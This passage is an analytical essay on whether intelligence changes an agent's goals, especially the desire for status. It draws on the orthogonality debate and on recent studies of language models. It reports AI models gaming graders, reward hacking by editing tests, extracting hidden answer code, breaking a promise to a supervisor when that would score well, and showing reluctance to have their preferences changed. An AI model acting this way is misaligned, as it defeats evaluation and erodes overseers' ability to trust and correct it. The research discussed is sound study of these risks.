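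If Ruth still wants respect only as a means, the learned account predicts instead that her desire will grow or fade with the usefulness of respect, and disappear if she could get everything she wanted without anyone's help. If she has come to want respect for itself, as Mill describes, years of experience in which respect brought her nothing could perhaps weaken the desire, but working out the truth would not be enough.

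An agent without human social drives is easier to predict. If LeCun and Zador are right about where drives come from, making it more intelligent would not by itself give it a love of dominance or admiration. Russell's argument implies that it might nevertheless seek control, and greater intelligence would help it notice when control was useful. It might also build a good reputation while people could refuse it money or switch it off. An observer could easily mistake this for vanity. (Language models are a less clear case, because people train them on human writing and often on human approval.)

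The difference would show once respect stopped being useful. If the machine had all the resources it needed and nobody could interfere with it, it would have no reason to care what people thought. Ruth, living alone on an island with everything she needed, would probably still wonder what people in the accounts department were saying about her.

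## Arguments that an intelligent agent would revise its goals, 2014 to 2026

Critics of the orthogonality thesis usually think that a highly intelligent agent would notice if its goal was stupid. Much of the dispute concerns Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The critics rarely discuss vanity, but if greater intelligence could lead a machine to give up making paperclips, it could perhaps lead Ruth to give up her love of admiration too.

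### Reflecting on a goal

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The orthogonality thesis uses a narrower sense of intelligence, skill at achieving goals, and in 2021 the philosophers Müller and Cannon based an objection on this difference. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports that Müller and Cannon state the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, a risk to humanity's survival, as follows.

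1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think the argument that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that people could not control would have to surpass them at everything that matters, but the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal is true only if intelligence means skill at getting what one wants. Ethics is one of the things that matter, they argue, so an agent that surpassed us at everything would also reason better about ethics, see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong, and choose a better goal. They tentatively conclude that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both claims true.

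Müller and Cannon add the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk readily assume it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They never let it conclude that killing people is bad or that it should keep its promises. Müller and Cannon say it seems arbitrary to allow the machine some of these thoughts and not others.

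Häggström, a mathematician, replies that the argument requires only intelligence in the sense of skill at achieving goals. He considers one by one the four things that Müller and Cannon had listed as what a defender might say about an intelligent agent.

1. It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because people can, and a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can.
2. It can reflect on them but doesn't. He is unsure. The agent will think about its instrumental goals all the time, but how often it thinks about its final goals may depend on how engineers design it.
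3. It reflects on them but doesn't revise them. He thinks this is nearly always true, for the reason that Bostrom gave: an agent judges a new goal by the one it still has.
4. It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because by an AI's goal we mean whatever it acts to achieve.

His answer about the Go machine depends on whether an "accessible" thought is one the machine can consider or one it can conclude is true. The machine can certainly consider whether killing people is bad. Whether it can conclude that killing is bad depends on whether that is true, because greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach. A clever agent is less likely to decide that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad when it leaves the number of wins unchanged. On this view, the machine's intelligence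 keeps it from wrongly concluding that killing is bad.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. The problem with this answer is that if every change of goal shows that the agent had some other goal all along, no agent that changed its goal could count as evidence against his position.

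People change their aims fairly often, and Häggström takes this as a sign of confusion, not of intelligence, since we don't know what our final goals are, if we have any, and so we try things until something suits us. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent to a machine that keeps to its final goal is a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose.

His argument applies best to an agent with a single goal. Ruth has several goals and can use one to judge another, so reflection could make her either more or less ambitious.

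Even if Müller and Cannon are right that an intelligent agent would reason its way to better ethics, the agent might not care any less about status. Killing people for applause is unethical, but there is much less of an ethical case against a pianist enjoying the applause at the end of a concert.

### Discovering what is right

Häggström's reply to the Go example assumes that "bad" means bad for the machine's own goal. He admits that it might mean something objective, but even then the machine might not care. If it learned that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, it could agree and kill everyone anyway, because it wants to win at Go.

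He says moral truth would change an agent's behaviour only if three disputed views are all correct. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them (a form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. He grants that if it does, most of his argument fails, including his answer to Lindenfors, which assumed that an agent could keep a goal such as making paperclips.

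Moral realists have a reasonable case that a superintelligence would learn moral truths. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody discovers such facts by observation alone, so the machine must be good at abstract reasoning, and it would be odd if that ability failed only in ethics. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet they can use their general intelligence to question their instincts.

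The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A machine can find a false belief in arithmetic because the belief will eventually contradict something else the machine believes, but a false moral view may contradict nothing. Someone who thinks only paperclips matter can work out the consequences for years without finding an inconsistency. If reasoning mostly makes an agent's views consistent with each other, its final views will depend on its initial ones.

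Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect a superintelligence to be moral, as Dung (2024) explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a machine that became very intelligent would probably, though not necessarily, become morally competent along the way.

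Dung answers that Bostrom's thesis concerns what an agent wants, not how well it reasons about morality. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on them. This is a good reply to anyone who infers good motives from moral skill alone. It less clearly answers Railton, who writes about being appropriately "responsive" to moral features. Someone who notices another person's pain and isn't moved at all hasn't responded appropriately.

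Internalists seem able to close the gap, because they think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the true figure lower.

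He argues that internalism doesn't help even if it is true, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and never feel any urge to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he means what he says when he calls something wrong. Similarly, if a machine called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that its moral judgement wasn't sincere, but the machine would still have killed everyone.

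A realist could reply that such a machine lacks a piece of knowledge, so it isn't as intelligent as we supposed. Dung would say that it lacks only a motive. So they disagree about whether intelligence includes caring about moral truths, which it doesn't in the narrow sense of "intelligence".

Dung also thinks that AI training methods give some support to orthogonality. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and they can train it to do well on almost any reward. Some video-game systems have learned to collect points very competently by going round in circles for ever. He says it remains an open question whether such arbitrary rewards could also train a system to handle a wide range of real tasks. If they can't, broad competence would put some limits on a system's goals.

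The argument that moral knowledge would cure Ruth of vanity depends on the further assumption that the moral truth condemns vanity. Häggström considers the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that only pleasure and pain count morally. A machine that acted on it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. It would seek admiration for itself only if that were an efficient source of pleasure, which seems unlikely. But if Aristotle was right that a good person wants honour in the right amount, moral knowledge might leave Ruth wanting nearly as much honour as she does now.

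### Pressure from other agents

An agent might also change its goals because other agents are watching. Bostrom allowed for this as an exception, and Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, think it could matter a great deal. They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment, from a weak one, that each combination is possible in at least one environment. Their examples depend on which other agents are present, so they count only against the strong thesis.

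In most of these cases, the agent expects that changing its goals will serve its old ones better, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly see its goals.

Suppose a machine promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Her being nice is worth 10 to the machine, and it loses 3 by giving the reward. Once she has been nice, the machine ends up with 10 if it breaks its promise and 7 if it keeps it. Alice foresees that it would break the promise and isn't nice, so the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine visibly rewrites itself so that it loses 5 if it breaks a promise. It would then end up with 5 if it broke the promise and 7 if it kept it, so Alice can trust it. The machine has gained 7 by its old goals, and it now cares about keeping promises.

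Being unable to lie can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. A machine that can't lie will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker will infer from silence that it is weak. If losing the castle is a loss of 10 and a raid is a loss of 2, the honest machine loses 5 on average, while a known liar loses only 2 because the attacker ignores its announcements and always raids.

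Stubbornness helps in bargaining. If two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to take less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both are like this, they will get nothing.

How much an agent would revise its goals depends on how powerful its rivals are. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change, and Miller and colleagues accept the full orthogonality thesis for that case. An agent with a few powerful rivals would probably make some changes. The extreme case is a large group of equally advanced machines in which falling slightly behind means death. Each machine puts a fraction p of its concern into goals that influence others and keeps 1 − p for what it originally wanted. Like people who need an ally, the machines choose whoever cares most about allies, so a machine with p at 51% is chosen over one at 50%. The others then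 have to raise their own p to catch up, and p rises towards one. The machines could agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to exceed it where only one potential partner could see.

An agent can lose its original goal even if each change it makes looks sensible at the time. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To become reliable allies, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The machine that originally wanted paperclips now wants to rid the universe of them. It could have prevented this by ruling out from the start any later change that was bad by its original goal, but then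 its ally would have trusted it less.

This argument doesn't clearly predict that an intelligent agent would care less about status. A machine looking for allies would benefit from caring more about them than about its own rank. But in a world of threats and hard bargains, it might come to hate small shares, want revenge even when taking it does the machine harm, and refuse ever to give in to blackmail. Together these traits resemble the touchiness about honour that once led gentlemen to fight duels.

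The argument applies less well to Ruth, since nobody can read her mind, though Miller and colleagues note that people often reveal their values by what they do. Intelligence also isn't enough to change her goals, because if she lived alone she would have no reason of this kind to alter them, however clever she became.

### Beliefs and values that change together

These arguments mostly treat an agent's goals as separate from its picture of the world. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, credits Jessica Taylor with the "obliqueness thesis", which holds that the two can't be separated so neatly. In the essay's summary of her view, some of what we call an agent's values depends on its concepts, its language and its limited ability to compute, so it will shift as these improve. Values would then be neither independent of intelligence nor fully determined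 by it, just as an oblique line is neither at right angles to an axis nor parallel to it.

One argument that an intelligent agent would revise its goals is that only a fairly intelligent agent can have consistent preferences about complicated things. For example, Ruth might think her firm's annual prize is a joke, yet be hurt if she didn't win it. She has never considered the two attitudes together. A better reasoner would, and would have to change at least one of them. Greater intelligence would then make her values more consistent, as it does her beliefs.

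An agent's concepts can change too. Ruth wants the respect of the accounts department. If she understood people much better, she might realise that the department as a whole has no opinion of her, only thirty people who each have several half-formed opinions that vary with their mood and with whoever spoke last. She would have to decide which facts about them she had wanted to be true all along, and her old desire may not settle that.

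It is also hard to separate beliefs from values. In an expected-utility calculation, doubling the probability of a situation and halving the utilities of its outcomes leaves their product the same. So an observer who sees only that Ruth prepares carefully for a dinner can't tell whether she thinks the director is likely to come or cares a great deal about what he would think if he did.

A defender of orthogonality can accept nearly all of this. Consistency rules out some combinations of desires, but a person can want status above everything else and still be consistent. When a concept breaks down, the agent can look for the nearest replacement, and Ruth might settle for the good opinion of most of the thirty on most days. We could also say her original desire was vague and she has made it more precise. That seems right for small adjustments, but less so if there are several very different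 replacements and nothing in the old desire favours any one of them.

Häggström reports a suggestion of Armstrong's that helps to compare these positions, which is to ask what goals an agent could settle on as it reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the agent could settle on almost any goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it could settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be an intermediate number of stable goals, each attracting agents whose initial goals are close to it.

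Obliqueness is compatible with an agent ending up with any of many different sets of goals, so it predicts that Ruth's desire for status would change but not that it would shrink. She might stop caring about the prize, or she might decide that it was never a joke and start caring about the prizes at other firms too.

### Goals that win and goals that lose

An agent can possibly hold a goal that agents hardly ever end up with, just as a ball can balance on top of a hill but nearly always ends up in a valley. The April 2026 essay relies on this distinction. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip machine could exist, which it calls logical orthogonality. It rejects what it calls empirical orthogonality, the claim that such goals remain a plausible result of real training, self-modification and competition.

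The author argues that a paperclip machine would be at a disadvantage against a rival that wants intelligence for its own sake. The machine must keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes completely, and it must go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it wants them only by an accident of training. The rival has to do neither. If the two start with equal resources, and the rival's grow by 5% a year and the paperclip machine's by 4%, the rival has 2.6 times as much after a century and more than 14,000 times as much after a thousand years. Following the British-born philosopher Nick Land, the author expects competition to favour intelligence as a final goal, but doesn't expect the winners to be kind to people.

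In this example neither machine has changed its goal. Selection changes which agents are common without changing what any of them wants. If all the ambitious people left Ruth's department, its average level of ambition would fall even though nobody had become less ambitious.

The growth rates are invented, and the real handicap might be tiny. A machine that can run the world's factories could surely store the definition of a paperclip with little trouble. It could also pursue intelligence as a means for as long as that was useful. The author grants this, but doubts that it would survive long reflection and surprises. A machine that values intelligence for its own sake, on the other hand, may waste resources on thinking it doesn't need. One commenter pointed out that ants do extremely well without being clever, and that small agents that copied themselves quickly might beat very intelligent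 ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

The strongest objection, in the author's view, is that a machine with a stupid goal might grow fast enough to eliminate every rival, and selection would then stop. The author thinks the machine would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. That is true, but it could do all these things in order to make paperclips, and no rival would be left to outgrow it.

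The essay also discusses status. People inherited a desire for it from other primates, and the author says that instead of staying literal, this desire led to category theory, rockets and people who ruin their lives over chess. This is meant to show that intelligence transforms a crude goal, but it may only show that intelligent people find new ways to be admired. Some mathematicians may care only about the theorem they prove, but many care very much about who proved it first. And if people give money and laboratories to those they admire, competition will favour a desire for admiration.

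The author says the view would lose support if increasingly capable models kept exactly the goals they were trained on, or if agents that pursue intelligence kept losing to single-minded ones. Experiments on AI systems can test at least some of this.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also argues from selection, but reaches a more reassuring conclusion. He thinks living things have values because they must keep themselves alive. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, which corrects the mistake before natural selection could by killing the animal. Among social animals, competition for food and mates produced dominance hierarchies, and Heylighen thinks the same instinct explains why people compete for wealth, power and status.

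Language models have a different history. People keep the ones that are useful to them, so Heylighen expects models to be submissive and even to flatter their users. LeCun and Zador had also said that AI lacks our evolved drive for dominance, and Heylighen's account further implies that selection pushes models towards submission. The account is less reassuring about the desire for approval. A system selected for pleasing people may not want to rule anyone, but it could easily come to act like someone who badly wants to be liked. Heylighen would say that such a system has only acquired a preference, with no drive of its own behind it.

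Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models because of the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant among too many possibilities to check. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe, and the real world has many more. He thinks that only an agent with many values can narrow the choices down before it starts to calculate. Language models learn such values, along with facts, from human writing. He says there is zero probability that a model asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production will suggest using human flesh.

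Heylighen's estimate of zero seems overconfident, and chess doesn't support his argument well. Chess programs beat every human player with the single goal of winning, because they have good ways of estimating which positions are promising. Heylighen says that such shortcuts don't carry over to the open world. But an agent could learn from human writing what usually matters in running a factory, and use that knowledge for a purpose the writers would hate. It would need many instrumental goals to do this, but it wouldn't need many final goals.

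If Heylighen is right that models absorb values from what people write, they will also absorb a concern with status. In print, people usually condemn murder but write much more favorably about ambition, for example in obituaries. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect a language model to crave dominance less than a person does, but no reason to expect it to care less about being admired.

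Bostrom could accept everything Heylighen says about language models, because Heylighen is describing what one way of building AI is likely to produce, and the orthogonality thesis only covers which agents are possible. The thesis is therefore little help in predicting whether the next system will be vain, which requires knowing about its training.

### What people expect of an intelligent agent

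Many people seem to find it natural that an intelligent agent would be morally good. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, examined this in nine studies with 3,895 participants. They preregistered all nine, publicly recording their plans in advance.

One study came close to Ruth's case. Participants read about a man of very low intelligence who takes a pill and becomes superhumanly intelligent, or about an AI that improves as much through a breakthrough in machine learning. They rated how moral the man or the AI was before and after the change on a seven-point scale. The man's rating rose by 0.22 points, and the AI's rose by 0.89 points more than his.

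Participants might have meant only that an intelligent agent understands morality better, which most defenders of orthogonality would accept. So in later studies Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. In a study of 362 people, participants still expected greater intelligence to improve both. Competence ratings rose by 2.41 points for the man and by about as much for the AI, while motivation ratings rose by 0.84 points for the man and 1.75 for the AI.

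In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the increase in intelligence would change the agent. The table gives the average expected change divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so a larger number means that people expected a bigger change or agreed more closely.

| Quality | Expected increase in the AI | Expected increase in the man |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
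| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

On average, people expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These expectations are compatible, since we might trust a surgeon more than a clerk and also know that she could do more harm. But the results on danger were inconsistent, and in the study of 362 people, the AI's danger rating fell slightly after the increase in intelligence.

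The questions about motivation may have partly measured competence. One asked whether the agent was unbiased and impartial, and an accurate reasoner could be unbiased without caring about anybody. Participants may also have been thinking of the AI systems they know. Myers and Everett say that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, people's expectations fit the AI systems now on sale but could be badly wrong about a system without such training.

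Participants also inferred greater intelligence from greater morality. In the study with the seven-point ratings of morality, some participants read that the man had become much more moral instead, and they rated him 0.55 points more intelligent. People may expect good qualities to go together. That would help explain why they picture a brilliant mind as modest, though Myers and Everett did not ask whether the man would still want admiration after taking the pill.

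## What trained AI systems show, 2022 to 2026

AI companies keep releasing more capable language models, and researchers can ask each one what it prefers and watch what it does. They can't make the same comparison with Ruth, because nobody can give her the pill that Myers and Everett's participants read about. Here, "wants" is shorthand for the patterns researchers find in the models. None of the experiments shows whether a model feels anything.

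Ethan Perez and colleagues started doing this on a large scale in 2022, using test questions that language models had written. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites their work as evidence that larger models are more likely to take the user's side even when the user is wrong. Because a model's answer to a single question may depend on the wording, later researchers looked for patterns across thousands of choices.

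### What models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. The result for each pair is a probability, such as an 84% chance that the model chooses the parrot.

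They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain all these choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average of 1, the property rights have an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible. If no set of numbers fits well, the model's preferences are incoherent.

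The numbers fitted better for more capable models. These models were also more decisive and less likely to have circular preferences like those of the driver in Omohundro's example. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular for fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time, so their preferences were not only a product of the A-or-B format.

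More capable models were also less willing to have their preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare having a preference reversed with other outcomes. For example, a model that prefers a parrot to a painting would be asked about coming to prefer the painting. Across many such pairs, the larger the model, the more closely its dislike of a reversal matched the strength of its original preference. We would expect this from Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their final goals.

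But a small model whose answers are nearly random can't show a clear pattern, so it will seem open to change even if it has no attitude towards being changed. Some of the trend may therefore reflect the increase in coherence rather than a separate change in attitude. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results don't show models actively resisting attempts to change them.

These results concern how orderly a model's preferences are, and a model with perfectly orderly preferences could rank applause first or last. Among measures of what models prefer, the closest to status is a score for power. Mazeika and colleagues rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and checked whether models preferred the outcomes with more. Larger models mostly disliked coercive power, which resembles dominance, though some capable models were exceptions. Models moderately liked non-coercive power, and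 this preference did not change with capability. Influence differs from admiration, but this result does not support the idea that more capable models care less about their position.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested patience, by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum 1 to 60 months later. Larger models' choices more closely fit the hyperbolic formula that psychologists use to describe how people discount delayed rewards. Mazeika and colleagues infer that these models give considerable weight to the distant future. The fit doesn't show this, because the formula describes patient and impatient agents equally well. With a discount rate of 0.05 per month, $1,000 in a year is worth $625 now, and with a rate of 5 it is worth about $16. To find out whether larger models are more patient, we would have to compare their discount rates. It is also unclear what $1,000 is worth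 to a language model, since it can't spend the money as a person would.

### Models that would rather not choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, suspected that forced choices had made models look more opinionated than they are, since a model with no preference still has to pick an option. They gave 24 models two further options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked which of two abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, the models chose one of these neutral options at least 48% of the time, and some always did.

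This shows that a ranking of a model's values can depend heavily on which answers the researcher allows, but it doesn't entirely undermine the earlier study. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, so a model with no preference should end up near 50%, and the formula allows for that. A model may also answer "depends" because the company that made it trained it to avoid taking sides.

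The same is true of trends with capability. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model twice, once from its abstract answers and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They then checked whether the rankings agreed more closely in more capable models, using the 16 models that had a score on a capability index.

| Neutral answers allowed in abstract questions | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between capability and consistency | p-value |
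|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| Yes | No | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.04 | 0.88 |

Only the second method suggests that capable models act in line with the values they profess, while the other two show no relationship. The second result is also fragile, because another standard measure of correlation gives 0.42 with a p-value of 0.11.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's choices match the ranking, and Claude models became less consistent. If a model's stated values don't reliably guide its choices even when they are in its instructions, we won't learn much about how it will act by asking whether it cares about status.

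### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more coherent preferences, but Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger models don't always make more coherent mistakes. Hägele's team wanted to know whether capable AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal.

To find out, they gave a model the same question at least 30 times. A model that wrongly answers C every time has a bias. One that answers A, then D, then B has a high variance. Statisticians can split the total error into these two parts:

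error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every mistake is the same and 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction.

Mistakes became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, whether on science questions, programming tasks or questions about AI safety. The effect of model size was less uniform. Within the Qwen3 family of models, which go up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), larger models' mistakes were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy.

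A model can be less erratic than another even if a higher share of its mistakes are incoherent. Suppose that a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. The large model makes far fewer mistakes and has half the variance, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67% because squared bias falls proportionally more than variance.

Inconsistent mistakes don't show that an agent has inconsistent goals. A chess beginner may lose in a different way each time even though she wants to win every game. Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error). The researchers infer that larger models learn the right objective sooner than they learn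 to pursue it steadily over many steps.

Their method measures bias as distance from a correct answer. There is no correct amount of admiration to want, so the method can't be applied directly to vanity. They also say their tasks rewarded roughly what the designers intended. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, models' consistent pursuit of it would come to account for most of the error as models improve.

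Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. These rankings are only impressions, and clever people may seem incoherent because they do more things, but the result goes against the idea that a highly intelligent mind settles on a single purpose.

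### Wanting the reward

Companies improve language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts at a task. A model could aim either to do the task or to get the score, just as Omohundro's chess robot could aim either to win games or to have a high number in its register. Pursuing the score is called reward-seeking, and it is the closest thing in these systems to a love of gratification.

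In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that a sufficiently capable learner would pursue the reward signal itself. They imagined giving an ideal agent a device that could alter everything it observed, including its reward. An agent that wanted only reward would use the device and ignore its task.

The argument assumes that the agent wants reward. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) questioned this in 2022, arguing that reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, which need not include any thought about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right. As far as anyone could tell from its behaviour, it wanted neither the reward nor the coin.

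Turner's argument shows that training by reward need not produce a desire for reward, but it still might. We can't find out by watching a model do well, because a model that wants to help and one that wants a high score behave identically whenever helping earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

Researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Code works equally well with either. If the first copy uses single marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point gap shows that the model follows the grader more than the company. Telling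 the model what the grader likes would not have worked as well, because capable models often treat such prompts as tests and give the answer the tester seems to want.

The method gave mostly sensible results on models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please the grader, the user or the company. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one long reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The later versions followed the grader more. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set the company against users, or either of them against European law.

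Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was both the least and the most honest in the table, depending on what it thought would score well. Anyone who tested it only when it thought honesty would score well would have concluded that further training had improved its character.

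Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Ruth's case because it follows one system as it becomes more capable. But the training that made o3 more capable also repeatedly rewarded it for satisfying graders. A student who spends ten years taking exams will probably get better at mathematics and also start to care a great deal about examiners, but we wouldn't say that her talent for mathematics made her care. Højmark and colleagues attribute the change to reinforcement learning and point out that they studied only one such course of training.

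Results from two other models support their explanation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both models on programming tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding-style question rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The training had rewarded cheating, so a general gain in intelligence probably does not explain the change.

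The method also can't show whether a model wants a high score for its own sake. A model might seek the grader's approval because it expects developers to modify it otherwise. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking, but only a desire for the score itself would be gratification in the usual sense. As with Ruth's desire for respect, researchers could in principle tell the two apart by making the grader's approval useless to the model and checking whether the model still seeks it.

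### Cheating by successive models

If capable models increasingly wanted high scores, we might expect them to cheat more on tests. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Companies now often measure it and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic (2026) investigated reward hacking in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the company's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares the two models on tasks that had no honest solution.

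| Task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 cheated | Claude Mythos Preview cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems | No special instructions | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible programming problems | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. The programming figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have involved as few as 40 attempts per model, and 45.0% and 37.5% would then differ by only three attempts. Oddly, Opus 4.6 cheated more on the screen tasks when told not to, which may also be chance. The clearest difference is that Mythos Preview was much better at following an instruction not to cheat.

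In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable.

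Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. By that figure, the model that cheated most was not the most capable, but the figure is low partly because METR counted cheating as failure. This scoring understates a model's ability when it cheats on problems it could have solved honestly, so we can't measure this model's ability without first deciding how to score its cheating.

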